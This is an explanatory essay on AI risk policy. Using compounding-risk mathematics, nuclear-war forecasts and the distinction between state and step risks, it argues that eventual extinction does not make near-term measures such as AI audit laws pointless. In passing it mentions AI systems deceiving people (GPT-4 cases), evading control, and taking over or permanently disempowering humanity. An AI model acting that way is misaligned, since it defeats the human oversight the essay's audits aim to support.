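# Short-run AI harm and long-run existential risk: why "we are all dead eventually" does not settle near-term policy

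## The two kinds of risk and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) already injures some of the people who use it, and many researchers fear that more capable AI could one day kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Governments, companies and research funders have to decide how much effort each danger deserves, and how soon. One objection to this whole exercise is that some catastrophe is bound to destroy humanity eventually, and everyone now alive will die of something, so the risk from AI is nothing special, or nothing anyone does about it will matter. The objection draws on probability, economics and ethics, and parts of it are sound, but it is much less clear that it bears on what anyone should do in the next few years.

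Legislators in Virginia may face a decision of that kind early in 2027. In 2026 the state's legislature told one of its commissions to recommend how Virginia might license independent auditors of AI models. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a bill to follow (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026). An auditor would look inside a developer's systems and check that the company obeys the law and follows its safety procedures. Illinois has already gone further with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the comparable laws of California and New York contain no such requirement.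 Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The audits required by the bill are meant to make certain accidents and crimes less likely in the late 2020s. Suppose a Virginia legislator votes against the bill because humanity will go extinct sooner or later, from AI or from something else, and no audit can change that. A colleague agrees, and adds that everyone in the chamber will be dead within a century whatever the auditors find. Both statements may well be true, but the first is about all of future time and the second is about the length of a human life, while the audits are meant to reduce risks over the next few years. There are more careful versions of this reasoning, and some of them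 survive the obvious replies. Judging any of them requires a few terms.

### Harm, existential risk and the time horizon

AI-enabled harm is damage that people or AI systems cause using AI that exists now or will soon. Examples include fraud with a cloned voice, a cyberattack, and an injury to someone who trusted a chatbot's bad answer. The damage can be of any size.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The loss must be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), classed a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as "endurable" disasters, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that an endurable disaster need not be an acceptable one. An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to kill anyone.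 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists two other outcomes beside extinction: AI systems that permanently disempower humanity, and a totalitarian regime so stable that nobody can ever remove it.

A single event could be both an "AI-enabled harm" and "existential." The first term refers to where the damage comes from and how soon the technology is available, and the second refers to how bad the damage is and whether anyone can repair it.

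"Catastrophic" is the usual word for the upper part of the range between one injured user and the end of humanity, but it has no settled meaning. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York chose 100 people, as Levi and colleagues report. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about catastrophes, defined as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves the word for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity can still recover. Measured in people, the highest of these thresholds is roughly 16 million times the lowest, yet it is still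 below existential risk.

A probability of catastrophe also means little without a time horizon, the span of time it covers. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, given that it hasn't happened before, that 1% is the period risk, which statisticians call the hazard. The cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once within the whole horizon. The chance of getting through ten years without it is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the cumulative risk over ten years is about 9.6%. This is slightly less than 10% because each later year can bring the first catastrophe only if the earlier years did not. The second year therefore adds 0.99 of a percentage point, and the tenth adds about 0.91. The same calculation works for any number of years, and the argument from eventual doom gets its force from increasing that number.

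The same risk can therefore be correctly given as 1% or 9.6%, depending on the period covered, which makes it easy to compare forecasts wrongly. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. Their own panel gave most kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Both figures could be right, because the first concerns extinction by 2100 and the second concerns, say, a million deaths by 2030. The difference between them doesn't show that the panel was three times as pessimistic.

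### Four dimensions under two labels

Public debate mostly uses two labels, "near-term" and "long-term", instead of these distinctions. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed researchers' definitions of the labels and found that they drew on four separate dimensions: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Some researchers used a different dimension for each label. For example, a career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced.

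Worries about AI differ in how capable the systems they concern are. Some involve existing technology, such as a predictive-policing program that sends patrols to the wrong streets, while others involve far more capable technology, such as a machine that outthinks people at nearly everything.

Prunkl and Whittlestone use "impacts" to refer to how far into the future AI's effects fall, which is partly a matter of how long they last. When a self-driving car crashes, most of the damage happens within a second. But Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask whether current AI's use of personal data might change what people expect of privacy for a long time, and whether unjust decisions by today's algorithms might lead to irreversible inequality. They focus most of their own work on such long-term effects of current AI because they think others have neglected them.

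Certainty is how well people understand the problem. Researchers can measure the bias of an algorithm that is already in use. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he did not worry about superintelligent machines for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. His point was about knowledge rather than timing, since he thought people could not work productively on a problem they knew so little about. Knowledge can also improve while the other dimensions stay the same. When Ng spoke, deception by AI systems was largely theoretical. In 2024 the mathematician Olle Häggström cited two cases involving OpenAI's GPT-4 in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, though he called them isolated and relatively harmless.

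The remaining dimension is extremity, meaning how severe the harm is. An unfair hiring program may deprive an applicant of a job, while extinction would kill everyone. Some funders openly use severity to decide what to support. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, wrote that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply.

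All four dimensions are matters of degree, and they tend to occur together. Someone who looks for the largest possible harms usually has to accept weaker evidence, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between extremity and certainty causes much of the hostility between researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones. Only two of the dimensions, capabilities and impacts, are directly about time. The other two, certainty and extremity, are reasons for caring about a problem, but people use "near-term" to convey them as well.

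The confusion has led to some unproductive arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worry did not assume an early date, so the survey did not rebut it. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important the problem was and whether working on it now could help.

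Debaters have continued in much the same way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, who criticised an international AI safety summit for its attention to "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". He treated the three phrases as interchangeable and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks, so he did not separate how severe a risk is, when it might occur and how certain it is. People who warn of catastrophe can be just as imprecise. The same paper finds that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who gives such warnings, uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms.

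### The labels on three cases

Particular cases make it easiest to see whether the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are good enough for ordinary purposes. In the first case, a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice today, and the user ends up in hospital. In the second, somebody uses AI to design a pathogen and starts a pandemic next year. In the third, the harm has no single date. Officials, companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, starting now, each time for a sensible local reason, and some decades later people discover that they cannot take them back.

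| Case | Capability of the AI | When the effects fall | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms a user today | Current | At once | High: the mechanism is familiar | One person |
| AI-assisted pandemic next year | Current, or slightly better | Within months | Low to moderate | Anything from a local outbreak to, at the extreme, extinction |
| Slow loss of human control | Current at the start, far more advanced at the end | From now on, and permanently | Low | Existential |

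People coined "near-term" for cases like the chatbot, and the label nearly fits, but it misleads about duration. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to the term, arguing that most of the problems it describes, such as bias and discrimination, will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can make people who work on them look short-sighted. The harm from a faulty chatbot has likewise already begun, but it need not end soon. It may also never meet any legal threshold for catastrophe, however many people it affects. The Illinois definition, for example, would not count sixty users hospitalized by sixty separate conversations, because it covers only people harmed in a single incident, and only if a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

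The pandemic doesn't fit neatly under either label. It is near-term in timing, since the technology is already available and the deaths come within months, but its scale is that of the disasters usually called long-term. How seriously to take such a case depends partly on evidence. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasons, and may revise. The panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. For the category that includes biological weapons, the estimate stayed above 10% even assuming they adopted practical precautions.

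Those percentages average the opinions of a panel, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The category also includes cyberattacks, and an attack that cost $100 billion would qualify even if it killed no one, so the panel gave no figure for a pandemic alone. Still, a large group of people who study AI think very large harms could occur within five years. A near-term harm can be very large without being existential. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, it would count, in Bostrom's terms, as endurable.

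The slow loss of control doesn't fit the labels for a different reason, which is that it has no single date. Its first steps are near-term and its last are long-term, and people could most easily turn back during the early ones. Those early steps also don't look existential. Writers on AI usually separate existential risks from social ones by scope and severity, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), and by that standard, letting software decide an office's routine cases would count as a social risk. Her title distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk, and the slow case is accumulative because the total loss can be final even if no single loss is large. An auditor who looked only for a single incident with more than 50 victims might never find anything to report.

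People who fear an existential catastrophe from AI often expect it quite soon. Yet the philosopher Huw Price notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that some critics want to push the risk "into the distant future" so that they can talk about immediate risks. He quotes a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Häggström recalls that in 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI had a median about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years, and people closer to the leading laboratories tended to give shorter ones. He writes that calling an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion", and he proposes dropping the terminology. Bristow and colleagues also find the term confusing, and add that it flatters people who apply it to themselves because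 it implies farsightedness.

The short forecasts may prove wrong, but that claim needs an argument, and calling the risk "long-term" only assumes it. A harm's severity and its date vary independently. A harm can even be both small and distant. For example, an AI system that garbles a line in a child's medical record today may cause a wrong prescription in 2060.

From here on, "short-run" and "long-run" refer only to the time horizon. The short run is the next few years, and the long run is decades or centuries. Severity is described separately, for example as an injury, a million deaths or extinction. The pandemic is therefore a short-run risk of mass death, with some smaller chance of extinction. The slow loss of control is a long-run existential risk that short-run decisions affect. The Virginia bill would be a short-run measure, and its value would depend on how much it lowered the chance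 of harms of differing severity.

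## The argument that a long enough time makes every risk fatal

"In the long run we are all dead" is probably John Maynard Keynes's most famous sentence, and people often quote it to mean that distant consequences don't matter. The British economist wrote it in 1923, in *A Tract on Monetary Reform*, while examining the theory that prices rise and fall in proportion to the amount of money in circulation. If a country doubles its banknotes and people's habits of holding money stay the same, prices should double. Keynes thought this was probably true in the long run, but he called the long run "a misleading guide to current affairs", because habits change in the meantime. By his rough figures, the cash circulating in Britain fell by about 14% between October 1920 and October 1922, while prices fell by a third. Most of the difference arose because people and businesses were keeping more of their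 purchasing power in cash and at the bank. An economist who knew only where prices would finally settle had little to offer anyone living through that slump, and Keynes compared him to someone who can say, during a storm, only that the sea will be calm once it is over.

His remark was therefore a complaint about economists who neglected the present. Equitable Growth's *A note on Niall Ferguson* defends this reading against the historian Niall Ferguson, who had taken the line as advice to seize the day. Keynes went on to explain what central banks could do about prices now. His objection also applies to people who argue that today's AI policy doesn't matter because humanity is doomed in the end. They treat a claim about the long run, which may be true, as an answer to a question about the next few years.

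### The premises

No one person seems to have introduced this argument into the debate about AI. It usually comes up as a passing remark, but it can be set out in full:

1. In every period, humanity runs some risk of an existential catastrophe.
2. That risk never falls below some fixed level greater than zero.
3. Time is unlimited, so there is always another period.

It follows that an existential catastrophe will happen sooner or later. The last step is to conclude that near-term policy makes no difference.

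In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog paraphrases the philosopher David Thorstad as making a similar argument. In this paraphrase, anyone who thinks existential risk is significant this century should expect it to be significant in other centuries too, "so we're doomed anyways!" Thorstad's own claim is narrower. He argues that the usual case for reducing existential risk overstates the value of doing so, not that it has no value.

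The first three premises do establish that catastrophe is certain. The calculation for a 1% risk over ten years works in the same way for any constant yearly risk r and any number of years N. The chance of survival is (1 − r)^N, so:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Since 1 − r is less than 1, multiplying it by itself enough times brings the chance of survival arbitrarily close to zero. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is 9.5% over a century, 63% over a millennium and more than 99.99% over ten thousand years. A smaller r only slows the process. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that at a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.0045%. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years at 0.1% a year is almost the same, because when the risk per period is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on that risk multiplied by the number of periods,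 which is 10 in both cases.

The argument doesn't require a constant risk. If the risk varies but never drops below, say, 0.01% a year, humanity's chance of surviving is no better than it would be at a constant 0.01%, and that chance also goes to zero over time. But the argument does require such a minimum, or something with the same effect.

### Why the minimum matters

Suppose the risk is r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second year given survival of the first, and so on. The chance of surviving every year is the infinite product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…. Because each risk is conditional on survival up to that year, the formula holds even if one year's danger depends on what happened in earlier years. If every yearly risk is below 100%, the product is greater than zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum.

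The proof uses the fact that, for any risk r, 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of surviving N years is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of those years' risks. If that sum grows without limit as N increases, the chance of survival falls towards zero. If the sum stays finite, the risks after some year add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year can't exceed this total, so humanity, if it gets that far, has a better than even chance of surviving for ever. Its chance of getting that far is positive, because only a finite number of years come before and it has some chance of surviving each one.

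For example, suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and falls each year by 2% of its previous value, to 0.98%, then 0.9604%, and so on. The yearly risks add up to 0.01/0.02, or one half, and the chance of catastrophe over all of future time is about 39%. If humanity survived the first two centuries, the chance of catastrophe at any time after that would be less than 1%.

The decline can also be less regular. Suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on through the squares. The chance of surviving one year is 3/4, two years 2/3, and three years 5/8. After k years it is (k + 2)/(2k + 2), which falls toward one half but never reaches it. Humanity is in some danger every year, yet has an even chance of never meeting a catastrophe. So the premise that every period carries some risk, which is often the only one people state, doesn't establish that doom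 is certain.

Catastrophe can also be certain when the yearly risk falls towards zero, if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving two years is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of surviving 99 years is one in 100, and of surviving 999 years one in 1,000. These yearly risks have no minimum above zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

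The argument therefore doesn't need a fixed minimum risk, since it also works if the risk declines slowly enough. Whether either pattern describes the real world is a question of fact. In favour of a minimum, asteroids will presumably remain a threat, and people can't easily unlearn how to build a dangerous technology. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a real chance that very advanced AI would nearly eliminate the possibility of human extinction for billions of years. A commenter on the same essay argues that, with or without AI, a civilisation spread over several star systems would be very hard to destroy completely.

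An example with invented numbers shows how powerful this second reason could be. If each settlement had a 1% chance of perishing in a given century, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all in that century would be one in 10,000 with two settlements and one in a million with three. If there were one settlement at first, and the survivors added another every century and refounded any that were lost, the risk of extinction would be 1/100 in the first century, 1/10,000 in the second, 1/1,000,000 in the third and so on, which adds up to only about 1%. But this calculation assumes that the settlements are independent, and a hostile AI that could travel between them, or that all of them had installed, would make them much more likely to perish together.

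Nobody knows which picture is right, so catastrophe isn't certain. Bentham's Bulldog asks the reader to suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk and, if it could, a 10% chance that nothing would destroy it on the way. Even these pessimistic figures leave a 1% chance of surviving for an extremely long time. Anyone who calls a catastrophe certain has to be certain that the risk will never fall fast enough, and it's hard to see what evidence could justify that.

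Time is probably not unlimited, but assuming a limit gives little more reason for optimism. The brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. If humanity never leaves, it will end by then even if it survives every other risk. If it does leave, it will eventually run into other physical limits, such as the last stars burning out. Over a billion years, a yearly risk of 0.1% is fatal for all practical purposes, while a yearly risk of one in ten billion adds up to less than 10%. For decisions about AI, the Sun matters mostly as an example of an end that is certain but extremely far away.

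### The nuclear forecasts

People reasoned in much the same way about nuclear weapons long before governments were concerned about AI. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official, appealed to what he called "statistical truth" in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists. He argued that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up by accident, folly or madness. He predicted that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

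Snow called this a certainty, but only if the powers failed to agree on restricting nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, and the arms race accelerated and other countries joined in. He admitted that an agreement would carry risks too, but argued that a sane person would prefer a risk to a certainty.

Snow's statistical point is about the number of weapons and states, and it doesn't provide a date. Being 99% sure of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly risk of about 37%, and Snow gave no grounds for a number anywhere near that high. The ten years passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. His defenders could point out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground, so his condition was not strictly met. But much of what he had feared did happen, since the arms race continued and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

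The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave odds instead, which makes his forecasts easier to assess. According to a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958), he told a rally that the human race had an even chance of still existing in 40 years, and that without a ban on the hydrogen bomb "sooner or later you'll get an explosion". When someone misquoted him as saying that humanity would most likely die out by the end of the century, Russell (1959) wrote back that he had said the chances were even.

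Russell became more pessimistic after that. In October 1961 he told a rally in Trafalgar Square that anyone there would need luck to survive another twelve months. When the interviewer in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963) reminded him that the year had passed, he replied that the world had been extremely lucky. He now put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century.

If the yearly risk is constant, even odds of survival over 40 years imply a risk of about 1.7% a year, and odds of three to one against survival over the rest of the century imply about 3.7%. Russell's warning in Trafalgar Square, taken literally, implied a risk of more than 50% in a single year. His estimate of the danger therefore changed a great deal within five years, although he thought throughout that it could end in extinction. Humanity's survival to 2001 is not strong evidence against his two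 long-range forecasts, because he had given it a chance of one in two and then of one in four. Snow's forecast of certainty was much easier to refute, because ten quiet years would have been enough if his conditions had clearly been met.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, stated the mathematical argument most directly. In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the last years of the Cold War, he imagines a man who plays Russian roulette repeatedly. With one bullet in six chambers, the man can expect to live three times as long as with one bullet in two. With 600 chambers and one pull a day, he has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the first month and may last several years, but his death is "merely delayed". According to Hellman, every small war, false alarm and computer fault is like a pull of the trigger on a nuclear gun with many chambers. Each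 danger is small, he argues, but over a century they make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

Hellman concluded that halving the world's nuclear arsenals would not change the outcome, and that even abolishing the weapons would not be enough, since people would still know how to build them. He argued that people had to stop threatening and fighting wars, a larger change than most arms negotiators were asking for. He called for this change, rather than giving up as a fatalist who accepted the rest of his argument might, because he didn't regard the yearly risk as fixed and thought catastrophe was inevitable only if people carried on as they were.

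Two decades later he tried to measure the risk. His March 2008 paper, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, judged the existing level of risk unacceptable. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) describes that paper as apparently the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. His method comes from engineering, and he explains it in a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, using the supersonic airliner Concorde. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, but its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Those were the first two steps of the accident that destroyed one, and an analyst could have counted them beforehand. Hellman looks in the same way at occasions when the world went part of the way towards nuclear war. During the Cuban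 missile crisis of 1962, for example, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it.

Hellman uses such evidence to estimate the risk of a failure of deterrence at roughly 1% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a child born today a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war in a lifetime of 85 years. The historical record is compatible with his figure but does little to confirm it. The world had about a 51% chance of getting through the 66 years he counts without a nuclear war if the annual risk was 1%, and a 94% chance if it was 0.1%. A constant risk of 7% a year is hard to believe, because it would have left less than a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

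Hellman also uses the same risk for every year, though he thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk of those 66 years. He spreads the risk evenly because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. This is a reasonable way to handle that ignorance over a human lifetime, but it isn't evidence that the risk will stay at 1% for ten thousand years, which someone would need to turn his estimate into a proof of doom.

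Hellman also changed his question. In the earlier essay, a lower probability only delayed the end. In the chapter, he says that a risk of one in 100 million a year, about the same as the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact, would be acceptable. Over unlimited time, a constant risk that small is as fatal as a risk of 1% a year, but Hellman accepts it because the average wait would be 100 million years. He also writes in the chapter that the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" makes no sense unless it refers to a specific period.

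*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models a probability of war that falls every year. If it falls by the same proportion each year, like the 1% risk that shrinks by 2% a year, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens stays below 100%, however high the starting value. If the yearly probability doesn't fall at all, a war is certain in the end.

They found that war is also certain if the probability keeps falling, but by a percentage that itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and people cut it by 2% in the first year, but their efforts slacken, so that each year's percentage cut is 2% smaller than the one before. The next cuts are 1.96% and then about 1.92%. The risk goes down every year but levels off at about 0.37%. Because it never falls below that level, war is certain given enough time.

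Avenhaus and his co-authors stressed that how fast the risk falls is especially important. If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is 39%. Halving the starting risk lowers this to about 22%, and so does doubling the yearly fall to 4%. But if the risk never falls, lowering the starting value isn't enough, because even a tiny constant risk is eventually fatal. The mathematics that fatalists use to argue that policy is irrelevant therefore gives anyone who cares about the very long run a reason to prefer policies that keep reducing the risk, such as institutions that learn from each accident, over equally large one-time improvements.

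A danger that humanity faces only during a single transition doesn't build up in this way, and some of the danger from AI may be of that kind. The fatalist can still insist that at least one risk is permanent. Suppose that is right, and an existential catastrophe is certain to happen one day.

### From certain doom to pointless policy

It still doesn't follow that near-term policy makes no difference. If a catastrophe is certain under every policy, its certainty is no reason to choose one policy over another, but it is also no reason to be indifferent between them. Indifference requires a further premise, that all that matters is whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. People rarely state this premise, perhaps because hardly anyone would accept it. It implies that a catastrophe next week would be no worse than one in a million years, and that a government could raise the yearly risk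 from 0.1% to 50% without making anything worse.

With a constant yearly risk r, the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/r years. This is the sum of the chances of still being alive at the start of each year, 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 and so on. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% a year therefore raises the average wait from 100 years to 1,000. A few very long survivals pull the average up, but the median wait also rises, from about 69 years to about 693.

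The same two levels of risk look very different depending on the horizon:

| Horizon | Cumulative risk at 1% a year | Cumulative risk at 0.1% a year | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 |
| 250 years | 91.9% | 22.1% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 years | 99.996% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 years | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.005 |

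The difference that policy makes grows for about two and a half centuries and then shrinks to almost nothing. Someone who argues from eventual doom considers only the bottom of the table, where the two policies look the same, and concludes that they are also the same at the top. At these two levels of risk, the choice of policy has almost no effect on whether anyone will be alive in ten thousand years, but a legislature is usually asking about the next ten years.

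The claim that the risk from AI is "nothing special" has a similar weakness. Over unlimited time, a danger of 1% a year and a danger of one in 100 million a year are both fatal, and in that sense AI might be no worse than asteroids. But the average wait is 100 years for the first and 100 million years for the second, which is a million times longer.

A more careful fatalist could reply that nobody expects an audit law to lower the yearly risk tenfold forever. It might help until the technology changes or a later government repeals it, and then the danger would return. Much policy does work this way, and the gain from it is much smaller. Suppose the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 1%, and a law like the one Virginia may consider in 2027 halves it for ten years, after which it returns to 1% permanently. (This is far more than one state's law could reasonably be expected to achieve,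 but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The chance of getting through the decade rises from 90.4% to 95.1%, and the expected date of the catastrophe is about five years later.

The catastrophe is still certain eventually, and five extra years is little compared with the nine centuries gained by a permanent tenfold cut in risk. But the law has also removed nearly half of the danger in the decade it was written for. The value of the extra time would depend on what people did with it, and on whether they could use it to keep the risk from returning.

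## Risks that build up year by year and risks of a single transition

The argument from eventual doom may be wrong to treat the danger from AI as one that recurs every year, like the danger from asteroids. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it grows the longer one stays there. The longer humanity is exposed to asteroids, the greater the chance that one strikes. Some man-made dangers are also state risks. For example, each further decade without an authority above national governments brings another chance of nuclear war. Bostrom's small-scale example is a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet while a sniper watches.

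A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and it disappears once the transition is over. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. His main candidate is the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. He says it "might be" a step risk, but only if AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In that case the danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and it might make little difference whether the jump took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

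A constant state risk makes extinction certain over unlimited time because each year multiplies the chance of survival by the same number below one. A step risk lowers that chance only once. If the step carries a 10% risk, humanity has a 90% chance of getting past it, however many years follow. To prove that extinction is certain, a fatalist has to show that some state risk will remain after the step, or that there will always be another step to take.

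### A yearly risk and a one-time risk

Suppose risk A is 0.1% every year. Risk B is a 10% risk that humanity faces once, at some point in the next ten years, and then 0.01% a century after that.

| Horizon | Cumulative risk from A | Cumulative risk from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 10.9% |

Over ten years, B is ten times as large as A. They are equal at about 105 years, and over a thousand years A is six times as large as B. Which risk is larger therefore depends on the horizon. B does become fatal over unlimited time, but only because a risk of 0.01% a century remains after the step, and at that rate the total takes nearly 600,000 years to reach 50%.

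The length of the horizon doesn't settle which risk to work on first, because the two have different deadlines. Suppose a government can fund only one programme, which would permanently halve either A or B. Halving A now cuts its thousand-year total from 63.2% to 39.4%, and starting ten years late still cuts it to 39.7%. Halving B now lowers the danger of the coming decade from 10% to 5%. Starting on B ten years late halves only the risk that remains, which lowers the thousand-year total by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. So only B has to be dealt with this decade, even though A may well deserve the larger effort in the end.

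Economists have used A's rate for real decisions. Matthew Rendall's Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) reports that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. Rendall finds the implied risk over one century plausible, if depressing, but thinks the totals for thousands of years are far too gloomy, partly because the calculation treats every danger as a state risk.

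### Which kind of risk AI is

The case for calling AI a step risk is that people will build the first superintelligent system only once. If they lose control, they may never get another chance, and if they keep control, the system could help them manage whatever comes next. In both cases the danger ends with the transition. Rendall argues on these grounds that treating superintelligence like nuclear war exaggerates the chance of catastrophe. He accepts that some risk might persist after the transition, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

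That exception is large, and the case for treating AI as a state risk starts from it. Developers release new models every year, and more people learn to use them. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. If such a model could help somebody design a pathogen, each year without good defences would give somebody another chance to try. Even if one company built a safe system, another could still build a dangerous one.

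To some extent these arguments are about different dangers. A sudden takeover by a superintelligent system looks like a risk of a single transition, while misuse by a growing number of people looks like a risk that builds up year by year. The slow loss of human control is harder to classify. It is a single transition, but it could take decades and go wrong in any year, and people might not know when it was over. Bostrom's remark that speed may hardly matter was about a jump lasting hours, and it doesn't apply to a transition that takes decades.

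In a mixed model, the risk comes with each major release instead of each year. Suppose, for illustration, that each major release carries a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe and that the industry makes four a year. The cumulative risk after ten years and 40 releases is about 18%, or about 33% if companies release twice as often. Under a pure state risk, the number of releases would not affect the total.

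If only 20 such releases are needed before somebody builds a system that provides lasting safety, the total risk is about 9.5%. This is practically the same as risk B, so the mixed model then describes a single step divided into 20 parts. If releases continue forever at the same risk, catastrophe becomes certain, as it does with a state risk. The model therefore avoids certain catastrophe only if the series ends or each release is sufficiently safer than the one before. Risk that comes with each release also matters for a law like Virginia's, because a company that makes four major releases between annual audits may already have taken most of the year's risk when the auditor arrives.

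The closest example in Bostrom's book is an imaginary weapon that, once invented, gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The invention happens once, but the total risk depends on how many wars follow. After seven wars, a catastrophe would be more likely than not. Bostrom suggests that people might want time before such an invention to learn how to avoid war. An AI breakthrough that every later criminal or government could exploit would create risk in much the same way.

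Uncertainty can also make a step risk look like a state risk. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and Rendall quotes Talbot Page's observation that for such a question there is "only one 'trial'". The answer doesn't change from year to year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can never destroy humanity, and a 50% chance that it poses a 2% risk of doing so each year. The risk in the first year is 1%. Compounding that 1% as a fixed rate gives a total of 63% after a century and almost 100% after a millennium. The correct totals are 43% and 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the danger doesn't exist. Surviving a century would also be evidence that it doesn't exist, and would lower the estimated yearly risk to about 0.23%. This reasoning can't show that the chance of there being no danger is anywhere near 50%, but it does show that a high risk estimate for next year doesn't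 prove that doom is inevitable, even if AI is a state risk.

### The time of perils

AI can be a risk of a single transition only if humanity can reach a safe state afterwards. The hypothesis that humanity could reach such a state is called the time of perils. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* gives the usual form of this hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period.

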